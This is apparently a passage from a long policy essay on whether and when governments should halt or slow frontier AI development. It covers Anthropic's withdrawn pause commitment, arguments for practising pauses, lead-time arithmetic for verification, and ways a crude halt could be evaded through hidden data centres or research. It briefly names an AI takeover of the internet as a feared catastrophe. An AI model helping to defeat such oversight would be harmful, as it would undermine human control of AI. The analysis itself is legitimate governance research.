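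Public concern also doesn't turn into policy by itself. Few people in the poll thought either party was better at handling AI, so a politician who opposes a slowdown may not lose many votes to one who supports it. And voters weigh AI against their other concerns. Still, a president who ordered a halt after a warning would probably start with a good deal of public sympathy, which is one of the things advocates of waiting worry they might lack.

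### Anthropic's dropped promise

A plan to halt AI later depends on people keeping a promise when that requires a large sacrifice. Anthropic made such a promise in its safety policy and later withdrew it, the best-known case of this in AI.

The first version of the policy, from September 2023, committed Anthropic to having stricter safeguards ready if a model reached a certain level of capability, and to pausing if they weren't ready. In February 2026 Anthropic replaced it with a version that has no general commitment to pause unilaterally.

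Anthropic (2026) gave three main reasons. First, it had found the thresholds far more ambiguous than it expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the tests weren't good enough to show that the risk was high. It supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were still ambiguous. By the time such studies finished, more powerful models were available.

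Second, governments had moved slowly, and the political climate had shifted towards competitiveness and economic growth. Anthropic had hoped that evidence that models had become dangerous would persuade governments to act. Third, the strictest safeguards might be impossible for one company to put in place alone. For example, protecting a model from the most capable foreign intelligence agencies would probably require the American government's help.

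Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) argues that if a careful company stopped while others continued, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the careful company could no longer do useful safety research. It acknowledges that this situation had not yet arisen. An Anthropic executive told Time that it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead", as quoted in Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

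Anthropic did retain two narrower promises to delay. It will hold back a highly capable model until it has a strong argument that the model is safe, provided it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. It will also delay if it has strong evidence that every competitor at that level has good safety measures and its own are worse. The first promise lapses once Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead. It would probably not apply today, since OpenAI's best model was roughly level with Anthropic's in November.

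#### Was it ever binding?

Holden Karnofsky, who led the policy's rewrite, argues in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic had always been able to revise it, and had said that it might drop key commitments if other developers didn't make similar ones. He accepts that people could easily have thought the commitments were firmer. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow the company closely thought it had broken its word, and that some concluded that safety commitments by AI companies are worthless.

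Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, analyse the change for GovAI, a research organisation. They confirm that the old policy had an escape clause in a footnote. The 2023 version applied only in an "extreme emergency", but in 2024 Anthropic widened it to cover any competitor that was about to pass a threshold without equivalent safeguards. They also explain that the old promise gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had reached a threshold, because reaching one could force a costly pause.

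Williams and Freund were unhappy about the change at first but came to see it more favourably, because they would rather a company be honest about what it will do than leave in place a promise it won't keep. But they also think something was lost, because an actual pause by Anthropic would have shown everyone that it took the danger seriously, and this might have pushed others to act. A published report that the risk is too high is unlikely to have the same effect if the company carries on anyway.

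#### What it means for a government's promises

Some of Anthropic's reasons apply much less to governments. A treaty binding the United States and China would address the fear that rivals would race ahead, and governments can provide the security that a company can't. A legislature can repeal a law, but it has to do so in public and usually with a majority in two chambers, whereas Anthropic needed only its own board's approval.

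Ambiguous thresholds would be just as much of a problem for governments. A safety institute deciding whether a model posed an "unacceptable risk" would use tests much like Anthropic's, and would face more pressure, because its decision could stop a whole industry. Officials who didn't want a halt could keep asking for another study. Anthropic's experience suggests that by the time the study was done, a newer model would have made it out of date.

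It is also worrying that Anthropic withdrew its promise before reaching the levels at which it would have been hardest to keep. Governments might do the same with a conditional treaty, renegotiating the trigger as AI approached it. OpenAI's slowdown in August is a partial counterexample, since it came when a model might already have crossed the threshold. But the slowdown was short, and OpenAI could end it at any time.

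### Would halting once make it easier to halt again?

In a short post in mid-2026, Katja Grace argued that if governments tend to hesitate when the time comes to stop, one response is to practice stopping. She was answering people who support a pause at some point but not yet.

Grace lists the usual reasons people give for pausing later rather than now. A pause at the last moment would let researchers use the most advanced AI for safety work. "Pausing credit" may be limited to a few months, and using it now would leave none for later. The public might turn against AI safety if a pause caused economic damage and no danger followed. And today's models aren't dangerous yet.

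She thinks the opposite of each is at least as likely. Stopping takes time, and AI would keep getting more dangerous while governments tried to do it. A pause now would make a later one more likely, because people would already have built the means to pause and used them once. Nobody should want to try this for the first time when everything depends on it. Many people also dislike AI but think nothing can stop it, and seeing their institutions stop it would show them otherwise and give them a reason to get involved. Finally, some models already seem somewhat dangerous, and by the time everyone is sure of the danger, it will be very late to begin a pause.

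OpenAI's experience gives some support to the point about machinery. Before July, the company didn't run its monitoring software on its cybersecurity tests, and its rules were unclear about who had to respond to an alert. It fixed much of this during a pause of a few weeks, because its staff had to decide what was safe to restart. It would stop faster a second time.

But a pause gives people practice only in the tasks it requires. OpenAI didn't need to count China's chips to stop its own training, so it learned nothing about how to count them. A domestic halt would give officials practice in writing orders, deciding what counts as safety research and checking that companies obeyed. They could practice verifying a rival's halt only with that rival.

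The point about belief is harder to check. Grace could support part of it by citing the Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, which warned before the September summit that important groups might not engage with the idea of pacing until the American or Chinese government treated it as a priority, or at least a possibility. That suggests people wait for a sign that slowing down is realistic. A short halt would be a very strong sign. Nobody has measured whether OpenAI's pause had this effect, but it probably didn't do much, since it was voluntary and most people never noticed it.

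#### The comparison with Covid

Critics replied that doing something once doesn't always make it easier to repeat. Most countries restricted daily life in 2020 to slow the spread of Covid-19. Governments learned a lot about vaccines and testing, but many people came to resent the restrictions, and opponents had time to organise. A government that tried to close schools again might meet more resistance than the first time.

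Grace's defenders answered that lockdowns were unpopular because they affected everybody. If frontier companies stopped training new models, most people could keep using existing AI and would notice very little. They also pointed to Operation Warp Speed, the American programme that helped companies develop and produce vaccines within a year, as an example the next such programme could start from.

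Both sides can be right about Covid, because it left behind better technical capacity and, in some places, less willingness to use it. People's willingness to repeat a measure seems to depend on whether they think afterwards that it was fair, that it worked and that it did more good than harm. If a halt on AI prevented a disaster, its opponents could say that none would have happened anyway. Giving the halt a visible purpose, such as fixing a known security problem or testing an inspection system, would therefore help people see afterwards whether it had achieved anything.

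Another critic compared an AI pause to halting the use of electricity until nobody could get electrocuted, and said something similar had happened with nuclear power. The usual complaint about nuclear power is that the restrictions became too hard to remove. If AI followed that pattern, a halt might last much longer than its supporters intended, which would be a serious problem for anyone who expects great benefits from AI. This objection is nearly the opposite of the one about Covid, since it implies that a first halt would make later restrictions easier to keep.

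#### Would an early halt use up support?

The strongest case for waiting is that a later halt could do much more good. If AI becomes able to do most safety research, a one-month halt then could be worth many months of halting now. Someone who thinks governments will agree to only one halt would want to save it for then. Some people also say that researchers would have learned almost nothing useful from a halt in 2023, just after GPT-4 came out.

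How much this matters depends on how an early halt changes the chance of a later one. Suppose a late halt would do ten times as much good as an early one. Let *p* be the chance of a late halt if there is no early one, and *q* the chance if there is. Waiting is then worth 10*p*, and halting early is worth 1 + 10*q*. The early halt is better if

*p* − *q* < 0.1.

An early halt would be worthwhile unless it cut the chance of a late one by more than ten percentage points. If it raised that chance, as Grace expects, it would help directly and also make a late halt more likely. This calculation leaves out the economic cost of the early halt and any advantage rivals would gain, and the factor of ten is only a guess. With a factor of 50, waiting would be better if an early halt cut the chance of a late one by more than two points.

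Nobody has good evidence about the size or even the direction of the effect. One commenter on Grace's post put the odds at about even. Campaigners for a pause tend to say that ideas become more popular as people get used to them, and that asking for support doesn't use it up. Their opponents worry that asking too soon would lose allies. Both could happen at once, with the public becoming more favourable and companies less so.

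Waiting could make a halt politically harder, because the companies will be richer, more people will depend on their products, and AI systems may become very good at writing persuasive articles against a halt. The help that researchers expect from advanced AI may also be uneven, since training works best on problems with answers that are easy to check. By the time of a late halt, AI might be superb at writing code but much less reliable at judging whether a plan for controlling AI is sound.

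#### When only one side stops

A halt can use up a lead over rivals, whether or not it uses up public support. If only American companies stopped, a two-week halt would use up roughly a thirteenth of the six-month lead that MIRI estimates, and a three-month halt about half. Halting early might then leave those companies less room to slow down or stop again when AI became more dangerous.

A one-sided halt could also discredit the idea of halting. If the United States stopped while the danger still looked small, and China caught up, American politicians would have a simple argument against stopping again, and the companies that had lost money would repeat it.

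Grace doesn't say in her post whether she means a national or an international pause, and her argument is much stronger for an international one. If the United States and China stopped together, neither would fall behind the other, and they would get practice at a joint halt, which nobody has done before. Her argument for a national halt works best if the halt is short. Two weeks would be long enough to find out whether the orders were clear and whether inspectors could tell that training had stopped. Governments could schedule a drill in advance, so that companies could plan around it and rivals wouldn't mistake it for a crisis.

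### Can preparation become a substitute for stopping?

People who want a halt now also worry that building the means to stop will replace stopping. Preparation appeals to politicians and companies because it lets them respond to public concern without giving up anything today. A company can support verification research for years while it trains ever more capable models, and answer calls for a halt by saying that the proper tools are still being developed.

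The reaction to the White House Accord shows how this could happen. According to Basu, the accord made self-regulation the government's answer to the summer's safety failures. Dario Amodei of Anthropic signed it but told reporters it was only "a start". David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, wrote that the companies were now "accepting responsibility" for safety, and Basu thought he was treating the job as finished. A weak agreement was more useful than none to someone who wanted no further rules.

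However, the accord contains very little pause capacity. It is evidence that voluntary safety promises can take the place of stronger action, but a working chip register or a team of trained inspectors is somewhat different. Those would be harder to use as an excuse for inaction, because a president who could verify that China had stopped could no longer say that a halt was impossible to check.

MIRI evidently thinks the risk is worth taking, since it proposes the off switch as a first step towards a worldwide halt. That makes sense as long as the preparation actually happens. The Pacing the Frontier statement is so open-ended that people could go on agreeing with it indefinitely without preparing anything.

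Outsiders could recognise a programme that was serious about stopping by its budget, a date by which inspectors could do a particular job, and a trigger that officials had agreed on while it was still some way off. The programme might also include regular drills, in which companies stopped some training and inspectors checked that they had. Companies would lose training time in each drill, so they would find it harder to support stopping in principle while avoiding it in practice. Washington and Beijing could test their incident channel in a similar way fairly easily, by each reporting a made-up incident to the other and timing the reply.

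## Does lead time revive the case for halting even if warnings come?

Yudkowsky's 2017 argument for acting early assumed that people would fail to recognise a warning. Another argument for acting early assumes that they will recognise it and that governments will then want to halt AI. It has four steps:

1. Governments need years to build the means for an international halt that each side can verify.
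2. AI may become dangerous enough to cause a catastrophe before those means are ready.
3. A warning gives governments a reason to hurry, but they still have to make and install equipment, train inspectors and agree on rules.
4. So if AI advances at full speed until the warning comes, governments may be unable to stop it in time, however clear the warning is.

MIRI uses the first step to argue for building an off switch soon, since the infrastructure "could take years". It gives mostly different reasons for not postponing the halt itself. Scher and colleagues write that nobody can reliably predict when a model will become dangerous, and that AI gets harder to control once such a model exists.

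### The arithmetic

The argument is easier to test with dates, counted in months from today:

- *L*, the lead time, is the month when the means to halt AI would be ready if governments started building now.
- *w* is the month when a convincing warning comes.
- *a*, the activation time, is how long development takes to stop once governments have both the warning and the means.
- *D*, the deadline, is the last month in which a completed halt would still prevent the catastrophe.

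Governments that wait for a warning can give the order only when they have both the warning and the means, so they give it in whichever of *L* and *w* comes later. Waiting works only if

max(*L*, *w*) + *a* ≤ *D*.

Suppose the means to halt take 36 months to build (*L*), using them to stop development takes another 3 months (*a*), and development must stop by month 30 (*D*). Even if the warning came tomorrow, development would not stop until month 39, so the halt would come at least nine months too late whatever the date of the warning.

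These numbers are illustrative. Thirty-six months is at the low end of the estimates for adding devices to existing chips, and nobody knows the deadline. But a guess of 30 months would not be unusual among people who fear a catastrophe. In a scenario the AI Futures Project published in July, superintelligence arrives in 2030 if governments do nothing. That is three to four years away, and a halt would have to come sooner.

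The formula also assumes that governments start building today. If they started only after the warning, the condition would be *w* + *L* + *a* ≤ *D*. Someone who expected the deadline in ten years would then need the warning by month 81, more than three years before the deadline.

Governments could also try to push back the deadline by slowing AI progress. If the catastrophe depends on how far AI has advanced, and progress runs at a fraction *r* of its present pace, the deadline moves from *D* to *D*/*r*. In the example, the deadline is 30 months away and the halt is complete in month 39, so 30/*r* must be at least 39. That means *r* can be at most about 0.77, so progress would have to slow by roughly a quarter. If the deadline were only 12 months away, *r* could be at most 0.31.

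This calculation assumes that the slowdown starts today, the pace then stays constant, the warning comes by month 36 and construction continues as before. A later start would require a much sharper slowdown. To move the 30-month deadline far enough, the pace would have to fall to 0.67 of its present level if the slowdown began a year from now, and to 0.40 if it began in two years.

### Can a warning shorten the lead time?

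The third step of the argument is only partly right. Fear can't speed up a chip factory much, but it can lead more people to work on a problem and governments to give up more secrecy. A government that let foreign inspectors read its code could do without some of the new devices.

However, the 36 months may already assume an emergency pace, as the estimates by Scher and Thiergart do. Suppose they do, and that governments work at a third of that pace until a warning comes. By month 12 they would have done four months' worth of work. If the warning came then, they would need another 32 months at the emergency pace, and development would stop in month 44.

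So a warning could speed up the work and make some of it unnecessary. The second effect would help more when the deadline is close. Governments that wanted to rely on it could agree now on what inspectors would be allowed to see in an emergency.

### When nobody knows the deadline

A fixed deadline makes the argument look more certain than it is. Suppose instead that the deadline has a 1 percent chance of passing each month. The chance that it passes before month 39 is then

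1 − 0.99³⁹ ≈ 32 percent.

This is the chance that waiting fails even if governments start building at full speed today and always get a clear warning by month 36. It would be 70 percent if the monthly chance were 3 percent, and about 4 percent if the monthly chance were 0.1 percent. If governments didn't start building until a warning in month 24, the halt would not be complete until month 63, and a 1 percent monthly chance would add up to 47 percent.

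The monthly chance probably isn't constant. In the model that Gan uses, AI takes 18 months at full speed to go from automating software engineering to outperforming the best human experts, and three-quarters of the danger comes in the last three months. If that is roughly right, a halt today would remove very little danger while AI was still weak, and its main benefit would be time to build verification and do safety research. That is a reason to save a halt for later, if we can tell when the last three months are about to begin. But *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* notes that a late pause can't undo risks already taken.

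#### Adding the cost

A halt is worthwhile if

fall in the chance of catastrophe × harm from the catastrophe > cost of the halt.

Suppose a halt starting now would remove four-fifths of the monthly danger. If that danger were 1 percent a month without a halt, halting would cut the chance of missing the deadline from 32 to 8 percent. It would then be worthwhile if its drawbacks were less than about a quarter of the harm from missing the deadline. If the danger were 0.1 percent a month, the chance would fall from about 4 to 1 percent, and the drawbacks would have to be less than about 3 percent of that harm.

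The answer then depends mostly on what the catastrophe is. If it were the AI takeover of the internet that Amodei fears, and it did $400 billion of damage, a quarter of that would be $100 billion, about what the world spends on AI chips and data centres in five weeks. A three-year halt would probably cost far more. If the catastrophe were human extinction, cutting its probability by even three percentage points would justify an enormous cost.

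The estimated loss from a halt depends on which activities stop. If companies moved their research chips to serving customers, people would at first get more AI services. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* looks at a more demanding policy, in which a company puts all its compute into safety research before it resumes development. Over five years, its customers would lose 13 percent of the value of its services, including all the value from the first two years. If safety research were more productive, seven and a half months of it might be enough, and customers would lose about 4 percent.

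The benefits are just as uncertain. In Gan's simulation, an 80 percent chance of catastrophe in a full-speed race falls to 27 percent if both countries pause for 12 months and do safety research, and to 7 percent if they pause for 24. But these reductions depend on the first country to finish being able to end the danger from the other. If both countries' programmes run to completion, the 24-month pause leaves the chance at 79 percent. The simulation also starts from a very high estimate of the danger, which Gan took from an AI Futures Project example.

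### Doesn't a halt today need the same machinery?

If governments can't verify an international halt until month 36, they can't verify one today either. Critics can therefore use the lead-time argument against halting now, because the lack of chip registers, inspectors and devices is at least as big a problem for an immediate halt as for one after a warning.

Advocates of an immediate halt can answer that governments could begin with a crude one, which relies on orders, idle chips and inspectors, and keep it in place while engineers build something better. MIRI's draft treaty already requires owners to switch off chips that inspectors can't check. Confirming that a data centre is idle is much easier than working out what a busy one is computing, because an idle one uses little power and gives off little heat.

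A crude halt could begin with the largest sites. Scher and colleagues suggest that governments might declare and bring under control every data centre with more than 100,000 H100s in the first ten days, and every one with more than 10,000 in the next thirty. They concede that a staged start would give countries more opportunity to hide chips.

Governments could then switch some of the chips back on, using slow cables to prevent large training runs. Scher and Thiergart describe dividing a data centre into groups of, for example, 128 chips, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones between groups. This would need only minor changes to existing technology, and inspectors wouldn't have to see any code. The measure is still rough, because a group of 128 H100s working alone could reach MIRI's training limit of 10²⁴ FLOP in about three months. Inspectors would therefore need smaller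 groups or some other check.

Better devices would come last, after governments were tracking the chips. MIRI is optimistic that engineers could then fit existing chips with secure monitoring in one to two years. An early halt could shorten the lead time, because part of the work is finding the chips and gathering them in known places.

#### How long the bridge has to hold

In the example, a crude halt that began today would have to last until month 39. The United States couldn't keep it up alone for that long, because China would catch up in about six months by MIRI's estimate or 12 by Gan's. So China would have to join within the first year, long before either country had the equipment to check on the other properly.

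MIRI suggests that an American pause could be leverage for a global one. The United States would stop first and threaten to restart if China refused to join. The threat is plausible for a few months but weakens as the American lead shrinks.

#### Where it would leak

The most obvious way around a halt is a hidden data centre. Baker and colleagues warn that sites that are underwater or otherwise well hidden would be hard to find using satellite images and public information. They add that known data centres could contain hidden rooms. Scher and colleagues thought in 2025 that large secret government facilities for AI probably didn't exist yet. A crude halt would give governments a strong reason to build them.

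Research on algorithms could continue almost anywhere, and it sometimes advances in jumps. MIRI's draft cites an estimate that a single invention, the transformer, cut the compute needed for training by a factor of 7.2, equal to about two years of ordinary progress. A similar discovery during the crude halt could make small hidden clusters dangerous with little warning.

Existing models would also help with that research if companies kept running them. In their draft, Scher and colleagues thought the models of August 2025 were not obviously capable enough to speed up the creation of superintelligence much. That is harder to believe now that Anthropic's model writes most of the company's code. A crude halt would have to restrict the use of AI for AI research, which inspectors would find much harder to check than a ban on large training runs.

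Governments would probably want exemptions too. MIRI's draft would allow less intrusive inspections at military and intelligence data centres, which are the sites a rival would suspect first.

The last problem is political opposition from chip owners. AI chips usually have a useful life of only a few years, so owners who had to switch them off until month 39 would lose most of the chips' value. They would lobby to restart, and they might sue. If the US government seized the chips instead, the Constitution would require it to pay for them. At the price MIRI gives for 2025, a million H100s would cost about $31 billion.

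A small leak wouldn't necessarily make the halt fail, because the halt only has to keep anyone from reaching the dangerous level before month 39. A hidden cluster of a few thousand chips might not reach that level in three years if it is far above today's frontier, but might if it is only one discovery away.

#### The bridge also helps people who wait

If a crude halt can hold for 39 months from today, people who prefer to wait for a warning can use a crude halt too. Suppose governments start building verification now, let AI development continue, and get a clear warning in month 20. They could order a crude halt within a month and would need to hold it for only 18 months. If everyone knew that the deadline was month 30, governments could start the halt in month 29 and hold it for ten months.

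But if a crude halt can't hold, an immediate halt fails along with the plan to wait. So lead time alone means that governments have to start building the means to halt AI development today, but not that they have to halt it today. If the deadline comes before those means are ready, governments will need a slowdown or a crude halt until they are.

The case for starting the crude halt now therefore needs further support. One argument is that the deadline is uncertain, since nobody will know when month 29 has come. Another is that the growing supply of chips makes a later halt easier to evade. But an early crude halt has to last longer, with worse equipment and probably less public fear to sustain it. People have a good reason to wait if they expect a clear warning well before the deadline, but not if they expect the first clear warning to be the catastrophe itself.

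### Building faster, slowing down or halting

Governments can close the gap in the example by bringing the halt forward, slowing AI to delay the deadline, or stopping progress for a while.

| Remedy | Needed if the deadline is month 30 | Needed if the deadline is month 12 | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build faster | Lead time of 27 months or less | Lead time of 9 months or less | Factories and negotiations are hard to hurry |
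| Slow down from today | At most 0.77 of the present pace | At most 0.31 of the present pace | A slowdown is hard to measure |
| Crude halt | At least 9 months' delay | At least 27 months' delay | Hidden chips, research and rivals |

Governments can also combine both measures. For the 30-month deadline, it would be enough to cut the lead time from 36 months to 32 and slow AI progress by 15 percent.

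The next table gives the chance that an unknown deadline passes before a verified halt is complete. It assumes that halving the pace of AI halves the monthly danger, and that a crude halt cuts it by four-fifths.

| Monthly chance that the deadline passes | No remedy | Build nine months faster | Half the present pace | Leaky crude halt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 70% | 60% | 45% | 21% |
| 1% | 32% | 26% | 18% | 8% |
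| 0.1% | 4% | 3% | 2% | 1% |

#### Building faster

Building faster reduces this danger the least, but it costs by far the least and doesn't delay AI's benefits. Under the AI Futures Project's plan, the first verification equipment would cost less than $10 billion, and later equipment would add perhaps 0.1 to 1 percent to the cost of each new data centre. By comparison, funders gave only $4 million to FlexHEG projects in 2024.

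Money would help most with research and training inspectors. It could plausibly cut a lead time of 36 months to 27. Cutting it to nine would probably require governments to rely on inspectors instead of new devices and accept the resulting loss of secrecy.

#### Slowing down

A modest slowdown could be enough to meet the 30-month deadline, and it would let companies keep improving their models. But inspectors can check whether a data centre is switched off much more easily than whether its owner is working at 77 percent of full speed. Experts told Fortune that AI companies want the government to help verify any slowdown.

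The type of slowdown matters too. Gan tested several rules for the leading country while its rival kept racing. A fixed limit on the share of compute that goes to research, combined with more safety research, cut the chance of catastrophe from 80 to 41 percent. A cap on monthly risk raised it to 97 percent, because the cap slowed the leader mostly near the end, when AI was already very capable, and this gave the rival time to catch up and build equally dangerous systems. A government that slows only its own companies should therefore slow them early and steadily.

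One option is to stop adding chips. Few factories make them, and those are easy to watch, so governments could verify a freeze before most of the machinery for a halt is built. In one calculation using the AI Futures Project's forecasting model, stopping growth in the compute used for experiments and training at the start of 2027 would delay the full automation of coding from 2030 to 2039, which is about a quarter of the normal pace. Stopping it two years later would delay the date only to 2031. The forecast could easily be wrong, but it suggests that an early freeze on chips would slow progress much more than the example requires.

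In *Datacenter Bans or AI Deregulation?*, Leahy and Alfour, who write for the campaign group ControlAI, oppose a milder version of this, an American ban on new data centres. They want to prohibit superintelligence itself. They object that people could still build dangerous AI in other countries or in existing data centres, and that the United States would weaken itself by acting alone. They are right that the ban would not halt AI development. It could still allow more time to build verification, though much less if other countries kept adding chips.

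The AI Futures Project's plan to delay superintelligence until 2040 would slow AI development for much longer than the example needs. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the plan would also make AI companies more open and spread power among more companies and countries.

#### Halting

A halt reduces danger the most if it holds, but it may gain less time than it lasts. On Gan's assumptions about how fast compute grows and how much it speeds up research, companies that kept adding chips during a nine-month halt starting today would resume with nearly three times as much compute. They would make up most of the lost time, so the 30-month deadline would come only about two months later. The same halt starting in month 21 would delay it by about six months.

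This is a serious problem for anyone who wants a short halt now and expects development to resume before verification is ready. Governments could avoid most of it by also stopping the growth in chips. The problem matters less for a crude halt that lasts until the verified one can replace it, because companies would never get to use the extra chips for training.

### Starting to build without agreeing on a halt

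MIRI thinks governments should start building an off switch for AI even though those governments don't agree a halt is needed. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, write that it "should be uncontroversial" that humanity should be able to stop AI development if it decides to. The same equipment would also help governments deal with terrorism and other dangers, so people who don't fear losing control of AI might support it.

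The draft treaty lists steps that could begin right away without requiring any company to stop training a model. Governments could locate AI chips, fund research on secure devices, run trial inspections using satellite data, and avoid building covert data centres. The United States could set up an interagency group to plan location checks.

"Uncontroversial" is too strong a word for the off switch. Most people might agree that governments should be able to stop a dangerous technology and still object to the surveillance this requires. Barnett and Scher themselves describe the off switch as difficult to implement and "not a complete strategy". They rate the risk that it leads to lasting authoritarian rule or some other harmful lock-in as medium, and its other main risks as low. Some opponents will also suspect that a government with an off switch would soon find a reason to use it.

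People who think the deadline is distant have less reason to hurry. With a deadline ten years away and a lead time of three, governments could start building as late as month 81 and still finish in time, provided they didn't wait for a warning first. By then the technology might be cheaper and less intrusive. But governments would have to be confident about the date. Even if the chance of the deadline passing were only 0.1 percent each month, the chance of it passing within 39 months would be about 4 percent. That risk may justify spending a few billion dollars on preparation but not a halt.

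Others accept that the danger may be close but think a halt would do too much harm. In July, Axios reported that roughly 40 percent of the stock market was tied to AI and that a third of American wealth was in shares. A sudden halt could therefore hurt many people who have never worked in the industry. Part of the loss in share value would be on paper, since existing models would still be useful, but people who had to sell their shares to pay for retirement would still lose money. Many officials also fear that a halt would give China the lead, though good verification could partly address this.
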